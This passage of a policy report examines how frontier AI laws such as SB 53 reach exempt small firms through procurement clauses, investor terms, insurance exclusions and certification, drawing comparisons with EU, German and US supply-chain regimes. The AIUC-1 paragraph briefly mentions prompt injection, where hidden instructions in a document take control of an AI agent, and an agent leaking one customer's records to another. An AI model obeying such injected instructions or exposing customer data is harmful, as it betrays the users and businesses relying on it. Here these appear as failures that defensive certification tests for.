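Differences between the samples help explain why these results differ. Bloomberg Law's sample goes back to the start of 2023, when few lawyers had AI clauses ready to use, and it draws on public filings, which usually include only contracts important to a listed company. Common Paper's sample is newer and consists of companies that chose a template with an AI clause in it. Neither sample is much evidence of what a bank puts in a contract that it writes on its own terms and sends to a small supplier.

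The best support for Mintz in the contract data comes from TermScout's *The 2026 Contract Trust Report* (2026). TermScout analysed thousands of agreements and reports that during 2025 AI clauses moved from separate addenda into the main sections on indemnities, audit rights and governance. An audit right over a vendor's AI would match Mintz's prediction in form, but TermScout's summary includes neither percentages nor the purpose of the audits. Lawyers who advise on such deals still put data and ownership first. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), published in The Licensing Journal, recommends settling who owns the AI's output, what the vendor may train on, and when it must return or delete data.

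Contract data can also miss demands that customers make earlier. Many large buyers send a supplier a long security questionnaire before they discuss terms. If a bank asked Dunmore, the invented legal software company with twenty employees, how it red-teams its models, and then signed Dunmore's standard contract, the contract wouldn't show the request. Nor would it show a request for accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Common Paper's report counts neither questionnaires nor requests for certificates, so Mintz may still be right about procurement checklists despite the report's low numbers.

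### Federal purchasing rules

The US government has gone further than most private customers by requiring its suppliers to pass AI terms on to their own suppliers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, introduced a clause for large language models on 19 October 2026. It used a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that works like a regulation until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking.

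GSA narrowed the clause considerably between the March draft and the final version. *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (Gibson Dunn, 2026) reports that the March draft would have made contractors pass its terms to vendors and subcontractors. They would also have had to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract, including those they didn't sell to the government. Under the June draft, the terms passed down to each subcontractor depended on its role, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). In the final version, only subcontractors that handle government data have to accept the terms, and the clause normally doesn't cover AI that contractors use internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Nvidia's chief external affairs officer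 had asked for roughly this, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists the kinds of subcontractor that the flow-down covers: those that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data under the contract. The contractor has to:

- use its best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and show that it has done so, partly with statements the subcontractors sign
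- report a material violation of the clause to the agency within 72 hours
- tell the agency within seven days about any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias, or makes its answers less truthful

The agency may also run its own automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend its use at any time.

The notice about weakened guardrails comes closest to the subject of SB 53, but it applies to ordinary changes, even when nobody is at risk. The 72-hour deadline happens to match New York's deadline for safety incidents, but it covers breaches of the contract. Wiley describes the clause as a safeguard for government data, and the earlier drafts moved steadily in that direction. The March version was titled "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". By June, according to the Association for Competitive Technology's comments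 to GSA (2026), the title referred to data within large language model systems.

Suppose a consultancy sells a federal agency a contract-review tool that runs on a model Dunmore developed. Because the agency's documents pass through the model, the consultancy has to put the clause in its agreement with Dunmore. Dunmore must then sign a statement of compliance and report changes early enough for the consultancy to meet its own deadlines. Dunmore can manage this while it controls the model. If it switched to a large developer's model, accessed over the internet, the developer might adjust the guardrails without announcing it, and Dunmore would have to test the model after each update to learn whether it had changes to report.

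Open models are only partly exempt. Contractors don't have to pass down the requirements about foreign ownership and control for a model whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data, but publishing only the weights isn't enough. Most well-known open models have only their weights published, so a small firm that builds on a Chinese one could lose federal work over its choice of model even if its own product was safe.

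Private buyers could copy the clause, as Zava (2026) urges in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. Zava recommends that customers ask for notice before a vendor changes its model, early access to the replacement, and a chance to run their own tests on it, but acknowledges that a private buyer can't assume it has GSA's bargaining power. The article came out less than six weeks after the clause took effect, so it doesn't show whether buyers are asking for these terms.

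The closest match to a frontier-law duty is in defence purchasing. Congress's annual defence law was enacted on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put that framework into its contracts. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will cover model weights, source code and training data, and will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The definition of these companies has no compute or revenue threshold, so a very small contractor could have to protect its weights to a government standard, whereas SB 53 lets large developers write their own.

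But the law set no date for any of this. It required only an implementation plan and a report to Congress by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring compares the AI rules with CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which began with the defence law for 2020 and became final in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would become final around 2031.

The same defence law, however, limits the contract clauses that the Pentagon can impose on commercial suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the Pentagon must list its special contract clauses for commercial products and may not require contractors to pass clauses outside that list to their commercial subcontractors. The list can include clauses based on statutes, so an AI security clause under section 1513 could presumably be on it. If the Pentagon leaves that clause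 off, the duty would mostly be limited to companies that deal with the Pentagon directly.

### Investors and acquirers

An investor who buys shares in a start-up usually asks the company to warrant facts, for example that it owns its technology and that nobody is suing it. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) publishes standard documents for these deals. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes them as the industry benchmark and commonly the starting point for a financing. If the association added a warranty on AI safety, thousands of start-ups could find it in their deal documents within a year.

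The association's account of its latest changes doesn't mention one. NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* attributes the changes to new market practice, a rule on bulk data transfers and the Outbound Investment Security Program, and also mentions better terms for investments paid in stages. This is weak evidence against Mintz because the October 2025 update came out only three days after Newsom signed SB 53, so the next revision will be a fairer test.

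The Outbound Investment Security Program, the Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI mentioned in an earlier section, uses training-compute thresholds and has already changed the standard financing documents. But that rule applies to investors themselves, who can be penalised for investments that break it. Under SB 53, an investor with a minority stake risks only the value of its shares, so it has much less reason to rewrite a contract.

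For most start-ups, a sensible question would also be short. Dunmore could warrant in a single sentence that it has never trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A careful investor might also ask about any large open-weight model that Dunmore has fine-tuned. Brill, however, has trained a frontier model despite having little revenue, so it has legal duties of its own, and any investor would want to know whether it has met them.

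In Observer's *How Regulatory Fragmentation Is Reshaping A.I. Startups* (2026), the founder of LaunchLemonade writes that investors now look at regulatory readiness as well as growth and customer retention. The founder's sample questions are whether the product can operate under EU rules, whether compliance will slow its growth, and whether being prepared could give it an advantage over competitors. These questions fit the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk products better than they fit SB 53, which the founder doesn't mention. The article includes no survey or estimate of how many investors ask such questions.

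An acquirer has a more concrete reason than a minority investor to care about a frontier law, because a large buyer can move a frontier developer into the upper tier, as Corwin would if it bought Brill. Before the sale, the buyer would want to know how much compute the target had used and whether it had any unreported incidents. The acquisitions part of Mintz's forecast is hard for outsiders to check, because the parties to a private sale seldom publish the agreement.

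### AI exclusions in insurance

Insurers have moved faster than investors, though mostly by refusing to cover AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the American market, published forms on generative AI in July 2025 that insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest applies to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when someone sues a business over an injury, damaged property, or certain other wrongs such as defamation. It removes cover for all of these if the harm arises out of generative AI. Two narrower forms remove only part of the cover.

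The insurance seller Trades Coverage counted how often insurers had told state regulators that they wanted to use such exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and 3,955 concerned types of policy that small businesses and contractors commonly buy.

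Those are counts of filings, so they are a poor guide to how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer that files one form in 49 states can produce 49 records. A filing in force lets the insurer use the exclusion, but the insurer may not have added it to any policy. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), uses the same 2,369 records, which don't support the claim in its title. The article does show that large insurers are interested, since W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed for these forms or similar ones by April.

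Joe Lam of ISO's parent company Verisk, who helped write the forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In the same article, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption in most types of policy but also saw reasons for insurers to hesitate. Almost every business now uses AI, so a policy that excludes it would be less attractive, and some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium.

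For a software company like Dunmore, the general liability forms would probably matter less than an AI exclusion in its errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. If Dunmore's software drafted a faulty contract, a law firm or its client would lose money. Errors and omissions insurance normally pays for that kind of loss, but general liability insurance doesn't. W.R. Berkley introduced such an exclusion in 2025 for errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. According to Insurance Journal, it removes cover for the use or development of AI, the policyholder's AI policies and procedures, and breaches of its legal duties about AI. Dunmore couldn't avoid that exclusion by writing a better risk framework.

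For this reason the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". Fire insurers helped to create building codes by insisting on safer buildings, but an insurer that excludes AI altogether sets no such conditions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. CSIS argues that for many companies an activity they can't insure is in effect forbidden. That overstates the effect on the average software supplier, since only 13 per cent of Common Paper's cloud contracts require the vendor to have insurance, but it may well be true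 of suppliers to hospitals and banks.

CSIS attributes the exclusions mostly to missing information, because an insurer can't see which models a customer runs or whether the controls the customer describes exist. It also points to lawsuits. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits increased by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9 per cent of the cases, copyright claims 11.2 per cent, and injuries such as privacy violations 10.2 per cent. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes another study, of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which businesses that only use AI hardly appeared. Insurers are mostly reacting to disputes of these kinds, which SB 53 doesn't address, so frontier laws don't explain the exclusions.

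Some in the industry think the broad exclusions are a mistake. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in coverage being available. The history of cyber insurance gives Doyle's view some support. The law firm Fenwick notes that older policies covered cyberattacks by default until insurers excluded them and then sold separate cyber policies. It thinks AI may be following a similar path.

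### Cover that depends on safety practices

A smaller part of the market offers cover on conditions. CSIS cites Beazley, whose underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before agreeing to insure a company, and Munich Re, which insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Another insurer, CFC, added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026. These products generally cap payouts at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is small next to the lawsuits facing OpenAI but more than enough for Dunmore.

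Insurers are starting to ask these questions for ordinary policies as well. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* reports that underwriters now ask how a company governs its models and where its data comes from. One underwriter looks at whether a product's underlying model tends to produce discriminatory results. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association discussed absolute AI exclusions and application-form questions at an April 2026 meeting. An answer on an application form can work much like a warranty, because an insurer may be able to refuse a claim if the answer was false.

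These questions, like SB 53's risk framework, require a company to explain how it manages AI, but they concern different risks. An underwriter who asks about discrimination and data sources is thinking of employment, privacy and copyright claims. A small firm could answer every question without considering biological weapons, which are among the risks SB 53 covers.

Of the practices Mintz named, red-teaming most closely matches an insurance condition. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). It sells insurance for AI agents to companies that pass its certification, AIUC-1. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy this way. According to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the certification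 involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or message take control of the agent.

This test probably doesn't come from SB 53. AIUC announced its plans two months before the Act became law, and LRQA, an AIUC-1 partner, says AIUC-1 builds on ISO 42001, the EU AI Act and guidance from two American technical bodies, NIST and MITRE. The test also looks for failures that would be serious for AIUC but that SB 53 wouldn't normally treat as critical safety incidents, such as an agent revealing one customer's records to another.

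It is unclear how much the certificate proves. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a security executive, compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents, an incentive the rating agencies didn't have. Zeltser also notes that the vendor picks its own auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. The paper advises buyers to check that the certificate covers the product they are buying.

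### What it costs and whether it wins business

Start-ups and their advocates often describe these demands as a burden but give few figures for it. Engine, the start-up advocacy group, cites estimates that notices, reports and impact assessments cost tens of thousands of dollars at first, with further costs later. Those estimates are for laws on high-risk decisions such as hiring and lending, so they don't measure what a firm spends answering customers or insurers. The founder writing in Observer says that spending on compliance engineers, lawyers and documentation sometimes rivals spending on the product, but gives no figure.

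Suppose Dunmore spent $40,000, or 1 per cent of its $4 million revenue, on a certificate and its supporting documents. If each new customer brought in $15,000 a year after costs, Dunmore would need three customers it wouldn't otherwise have won to recover the money in the first year.

People who sell or favour compliance say it will bring in customers. Mintz thinks start-ups that build in governance early will stand out from competitors and find partnerships, funding and acquisitions easier. According to an Observer article, good preparation gets a company into regulated markets sooner and spares it expensive redesigns. Zeltser is more cautious. He writes that the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 would be customers asking for it, although an early adopter can also use it to build trust.

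None of them counts the deals firms won because they had a certificate or lost because they didn't. The examples are also big companies. LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters of AIUC-1, and ElevenLabs is valued at $11 billion. A firm like Dunmore has less money to spend and fewer customers to spread the cost over. It might still benefit if customers accepted one certificate in place of dozens of different questionnaires.

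## How earlier laws reached firms they exempted

The frontier AI laws are too new to show how many exempt firms they will reach by contract, so older laws on other subjects give better evidence. The EU's sustainability-reporting rules, Germany's supply-chain law and the US conflict-minerals rule all placed duties on large or listed companies, which then sent questions to suppliers that had no duties of their own. US defence cybersecurity rules go further by requiring contractors to pass the duties on. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, also requires contracts with suppliers that process personal data, but it regulates those suppliers directly, so it is weaker evidence of what happens to exempt firms.

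### EU sustainability reporting

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive came into force in January 2023 and requires large companies to publish data on their environmental and social effects. It was due to cover nearly 50,000 companies, up from about 11,000 under the previous rules, according to *Data Requests in Value Chains* (Niemann, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025). Large listed companies reported first, on their 2024 results. Small and medium-sized firms generally had no duty to report.

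The directive still affected exempt firms because a covered company has to describe its suppliers and customers as well as its own operations. A supermarket that reports the emissions behind the food it sells needs figures from growers, or a way to estimate them. Covered companies therefore sent out questionnaires and codes of conduct, and asked suppliers to enter data on online portals. The European Commission (2026) calls this the trickle-down effect.

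In November and December 2024, Niemann and colleagues surveyed a standing panel of 2,214 Dutch firms with between 2 and 250 full-time staff, and 431 replied. Six per cent regularly received requests for sustainability data from customers or suppliers, 18 per cent received them occasionally, and 5 per cent expected them soon. Seventy-two per cent received none.

Of firms with 11 to 50 staff, 43 per cent had received or expected requests, compared with 71 per cent of firms with 51 to 250 staff. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *The effects of the CSRD on SMEs* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that 65 per cent of firms with more than 50 employees were already receiving requests. The invented firms Dunmore and Everett, with 20 and 30 employees, would be in the 11 to 50 group.

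These are unusually good figures for pass-through because the panel existed before the survey, so its members hadn't joined out of frustration with paperwork. The researchers also recruited 127 firms through social media and newsletters, but the journal article's percentages come only from the panel. Four out of five panel members didn't reply, which may have biased the results. A bigger weakness is that nobody ran the same survey before the directive. In 48 interviews, both small and large firms told the researchers that the directive had increased requests substantially, but interviews can't establish the percentage increase. The firms also said that many requests were older than the directive and came from earlier laws, customers' own policies or certification schemes. The directive itself had therefore probably reached fewer than 24 per cent of Dutch firms by late 2024. That share may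 have risen afterwards, since covered companies had not yet published their first reports.

Customers often asked for data that small firms didn't have. Half of the firms that received requests had to answer questions about energy and emissions, and 45 per cent about materials and waste. Yet only 21 per cent of all the firms surveyed thought emissions were relevant to their business and collected data on them, compared with 52 per cent for health and safety. One construction firm told the researchers that a customer who asks for ten figures often needs only two.

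About 60 per cent of firms rated their ability to answer as good and 14 per cent as poor. Their main complaints were paperwork and a lack of expertise, and one respondent described paying for subscriptions to several assessment platforms because different customers used different ones. Niemann and colleagues recorded ratings of this burden on a five-point scale, so their results don't give a cost per firm. A large construction company expected to drop subcontractors that couldn't supply data.

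Some covered companies found a way to ask less of their suppliers. One health insurer estimated emissions by multiplying its spending on each branch of healthcare by published emission figures for that branch, so it didn't have to send a form to every clinic. The estimate is less accurate than a measurement, but it requires no work from the clinics.

### The EU's cap on requests

From the start, EU law barred the official reporting standards from calling for more information from small suppliers than a simplified standard for small listed companies contained. But that rule constrained the people who wrote the standards, not customers, so a customer could still ask for more. Linklaters' *EU CSRD and your supply chain* describes large companies sending detailed questionnaires to every supplier, however small. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), which amended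 the rules, acknowledges that disproportionate requests continued "notwithstanding the existing limitations".

The case for stronger limits came largely from business. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports industry associations' complaints about the trickle-down effect and small firms' fear that customers and banks would undo their lighter treatment. It also cites an earlier consultation on reporting rules in general, in which 119 of the 193 responses came from companies and business associations. These groups have an interest in describing the burden as heavy. The Dutch survey supports their claims about firms with more than 50 staff, but offers much less support for their claims about the smallest firms.

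The 2026 directive first reduced the number of companies with a reason to ask smaller firms for information. Only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover now have to report. Commission staff had estimated that the original proposal, which had the same employee threshold but a lower financial one, would exempt about 80 per cent of the companies then covered.

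The directive then created a "value chain cap" for suppliers and customers with up to 1,000 employees. A voluntary reporting standard sets the most that a covered company may require from them for its sustainability report, and four rules give the cap legal force:

- a protected firm may refuse to provide anything beyond the standard
- a contract term that requires more is not binding, though the rest of the contract stands
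- a covered company that asks for more must identify the extra items and tell the firm that it may refuse
- a covered company that reports without the extra information has still complied

The last of these is a safe harbour, a course of action that the law treats as compliance. It may help the most, because it removes the customer's legal reason for asking. The right to refuse is less useful to a 30-person supplier whose customer can easily buy from somebody else.

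The voluntary standard also works as a common form. If a supplier needs 15 hours to answer one questionnaire, answering a different one for each of ten customers would take 150 hours, whereas a single form that all ten accept would take 15. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2013/34/EU* (2026), which contains the standard, sets a lower cap for firms with ten or fewer employees by making some of the harder environmental disclosures optional. An earlier version of the form, published in late 2024, was wholly voluntary. Niemann and colleagues doubted that it would simplify much while customers could still demand other data by contract, a problem the new cap addresses.

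The cap applies only to requests made for sustainability reports, so a customer may still ask for the same data to manage its own risks. The Commission encourages banks and insurers to keep to the standard in their other requests but doesn't require them to. A company with 1,500 employees and €300 million in turnover neither has to report nor is protected by the cap.

It is too early to know whether the cap works. The Commission adopted the standard on 3 July 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months, with a possible extension, to examine it, according to *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards*, a notice from Poland's audit regulator, PANA. The cap applies to value-chain reporting from the 2027 financial year, and companies will publish the first of those reports in 2028.

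### Germany's supply-chain law

Germany's Supply Chain Act took effect in 2023 and covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, according to *LkSG*, a statement by the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK). These companies must look for human-rights and environmental abuses in their own operations and among their suppliers. Smaller companies have no such duty, but covered companies have to ask their suppliers for information because they can't judge conditions in the suppliers' factories without it.

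*Effects of a supply chain regulation* (Kolev and Neligan, 2022) surveyed German companies about a year before the Act took effect. Almost 41 per cent said the Act affected them directly or indirectly, and the share was nearly as high among small companies. Another 20 per cent couldn't tell. Nearly 8 per cent planned to stop supplying companies affected by the Act, and one in five intended to raise prices to pay for compliance.

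All of these were expectations. A company can consider itself affected without ever receiving a questionnaire, which may partly explain why the figure is so much higher than the Dutch one for requests received. The two surveys also concerned different laws in different countries.

*Due diligence* (Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan, 2024) reports a second survey, taken a year after the Act took effect. It found that the Act still affected far more companies than it covered, because many were customers or suppliers of covered ones. The survey also allows a rough check on the plans companies reported in the first. In 2022, 18 per cent of companies planned to buy their inputs only from countries that respect human rights and environmental standards. By the second survey, a little more than one in eight had decided to buy or produce more in countries with high standards. Fewer companies met this easier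 test, so the earlier plans probably overstated what companies went on to do.

The same paper reports that German clothing imports from countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20 per cent after the Act took effect. It attributes the fall to the Act because German demand didn't seem to have shrunk. If that is right, some foreign suppliers lost orders instead of receiving questionnaires, and a survey of German companies would miss them. But one year of trade data is weak evidence of the cause, and both papers come from the German Economic Institute, which is close to employers and argues for narrower rules.

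The first remedy was guidance from BAFA, the federal office that enforces the Act, on what covered companies can and cannot ask of their suppliers, with separate answers for small firms (BAFA, *Collaboration in the supply chain*). The government later drafted an amendment to remove the duty to publish reports. DIHK welcomed it but asked for more relief, so businesses evidently still found the Act burdensome.

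The EU's own due-diligence law, which will apply from July 2029, restricts when a company can ask its business partners for information, whereas the sustainability cap limits how much it can ask for. Under the 2026 directive, the law will cover only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. A covered company must first work out where serious harm is most likely, using information it can reasonably get, normally without asking business partners. It then looks closely only at those areas. If a partner there has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company should ask it for information only when it can't reasonably find that information elsewhere.

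### The US conflict-minerals rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to a rule for companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. If their products need tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold, they must investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country, where armed groups profit from mining. The rule doesn't cover private companies that don't file these reports, although many of them make components for those products.

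Few companies file conflict-mineral reports. The number fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, according to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*, and was 1,017 in 2023. Each of these companies may have a long chain of suppliers. For example, a phone maker buys circuit boards from a company that buys solder from a second, which buys tin from a third. The phone maker has to make a reasonable inquiry about where the tin came from, so each supplier passes its questions to the next until they reach a smelter. International Trade Today's *GAO Report Conflict Minerals Law Hasn't Worked as Intended* (2024) lists supplier questionnaires, documents from smelters, and audits of smelters and refiners among the methods companies use.

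*Conflict Minerals*, a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimates that 63 per cent of the companies that filed in 2023 reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of the companies that then investigated further, 62 per cent couldn't determine the source. The figure for 2022 was 53 per cent, and GAO noted then that the results of companies' inquiries had changed little since 2015. The 2023 estimates come from a sample of 100 companies, so the increase may be due to chance. Gold is especially hard to trace because smugglers take much of it out of Congo before selling it.

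About a thousand companies had been sending questions down their supply chains for ten years, and more than half of those that investigated most thoroughly still couldn't answer them. Their suppliers had to respond anyway, and GAO's percentages don't include the cost of responding.

The rule does not penalise a company for discovering that a purchase financed an armed group; the company only has to report it. The government has also relaxed enforcement. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) says that companies still have relief from some of the due-diligence provisions but must make a good-faith inquiry about the country of origin. This relief helps the companies that file more than it helps their suppliers, because the inquiry produces the questionnaires. Smelter audits are more useful to suppliers, since one audit can answer the same question for every company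 that buys the smelter's metal.

### US defence cybersecurity certification

The Defense Department's certification programme for contractors, CMMC, requires them to pass its requirements on to their subcontractors. It applies only to contractors and subcontractors that will store, process or send either of two kinds of unclassified government information, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024). The programme has no exemption for small firms as such, but it exempts contracts that are solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

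The programme rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies the requirements to subcontractors at all tiers. Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* explains that a subcontractor must reach the required security level before the main contractor can give it the work or share the information. A ten-person machine shop that makes a part from a controlled drawing must therefore reach that level before it sees the drawing.

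The department expects this to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, about two-thirds of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives the expected number of small entities year by year.

| Year of the rollout | Small entities the programme is expected to affect |
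|---|---|
| 1 | 1,104 |
| 2 | 5,565 |
| 3 | 18,554 |
| 4 | 229,818 |

These are all forecasts, and the rollout is only about a year old. They show how far a compulsory flow-down is meant to reach, but not how many small firms will get certified, pay for help, or give up defence work.

The department wanted certificates because contractors could previously vouch for their own security, as BDO notes. A main contractor could pass down a security clause and receive little more than a promise from the subcontractor. Under the new programme, some firms may still assess themselves, but others need an outside assessment, and a false statement can lead to contract termination or a fraud claim.

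A certificate should also save a small firm work, because it can show the same one to every main contractor. This is the idea behind mutual recognition, in which several customers accept one assessment instead of each running their own. But Fenwick points out that main contractors have no automated way to look up a subcontractor's status in the department's database. They still have to ask for proof, though certification shortens the questionnaire.

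### How well the comparisons fit frontier AI

The older laws are a useful comparison for AI only to the extent that a frontier developer depends on other firms in the same way. A company needs information from other firms to complete a sustainability report, a human-rights check or a minerals inquiry. But Arden, the invented laboratory with $4 billion in revenue, can use its own staff to do most of what California's SB 53 requires, because its main duties under that law concern its own model.

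| Older regime | What the covered company needs from others | Main figure | Closest match in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting | Data or estimates from its value chain | 24% of small Dutch firms had received requests (measured) | Suppliers to high-risk systems under the EU AI Act |
| German Supply Chain Act | Information about suppliers' conduct | Almost 41% of firms said the Act affected them (expectation) | Checks on firms that supply data or labour |
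| US conflict-minerals rule | Answers from a long chain of suppliers | 62% of companies that investigated further couldn't find the source (measured) | Tracing the origin of training data |
| US defence certification | Protection of information it shares | About 230,000 small entities (forecast) | Cloud providers and evaluators with access to model weights |

Pass-through to customers should therefore be weaker than in the Dutch survey. Arden doesn't need figures from Dunmore to write its risk framework or transparency report. It may want Dunmore to report quickly if it sees Arden's model do something dangerous, but reporting a rare event takes much less work than answering an annual data request.

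The number of small firms reached also depends on how many companies a law covers. Early estimates put 3,000 to 6,000 Dutch companies under the sustainability directive, in a country with about 313,000 small and medium-sized firms that have employees. If 24 per cent of those firms received requests, that is about 75,000 firms, or 12 to 25 for each covered company. At the same rate, fifteen frontier developers would send requests to fewer than 400 small firms. If each developer had 400 suppliers and sent requests to all of them, the total would be at most 6,000 firms. This comparison is rough, because some Dutch requests came from abroad or had nothing to do with the directive, and a large AI developer may have far more suppliers than an average Dutch company.

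The defence programme is the better comparison for evaluators and infrastructure suppliers. Its duties apply to companies of any size that handle sensitive information. If Arden applied the same principle to its model weights, the cloud company that stores them would need strong security, and so would Everett if its testers worked with the weights directly. Dunmore would not, because it would only send questions to the model over the internet. But defence contractors must pass the duty on, whereas SB 53 lets the developer decide whether to do so. The programme therefore shows which AI suppliers are most likely to face security demands, but its figure of 230,000 small entities can't be used to estimate how many will.

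An evaluator is also harder to replace with an estimate than a clinic is. The Dutch health insurer could use an average for its sector, but Arden can't use an average to find out whether its newest model can help someone build a weapon. Arden could still run the tests itself, since SB 53 doesn't require it to hire outside evaluators. It could do the same under Illinois law, because the audits Illinois will require from 2028 need not include testing the model.

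The minerals rule shows that information can be hard to get through a long supply chain. A developer that asked a data supplier where its material came from might learn only the name of another supplier. Arden deals directly with Everett, so its questions are much more likely to get useful answers.

Sustainability reporting is more like the EU AI Act than any of the American frontier laws. The maker of a high-risk system will need information from its component suppliers, much as a supermarket needs figures from its growers. Schnurr worries about a flood of broad requests, which is close to what happened to the larger of the small Dutch firms. A cap could work under the AI Act too, but the EU would first have to agree on a list of what a component supplier should provide. The failure of the first sustainability limits suggests that the list would also have to bind the companies sending the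 requests, and that they would need a safe harbour if they asked only for what is on the list.
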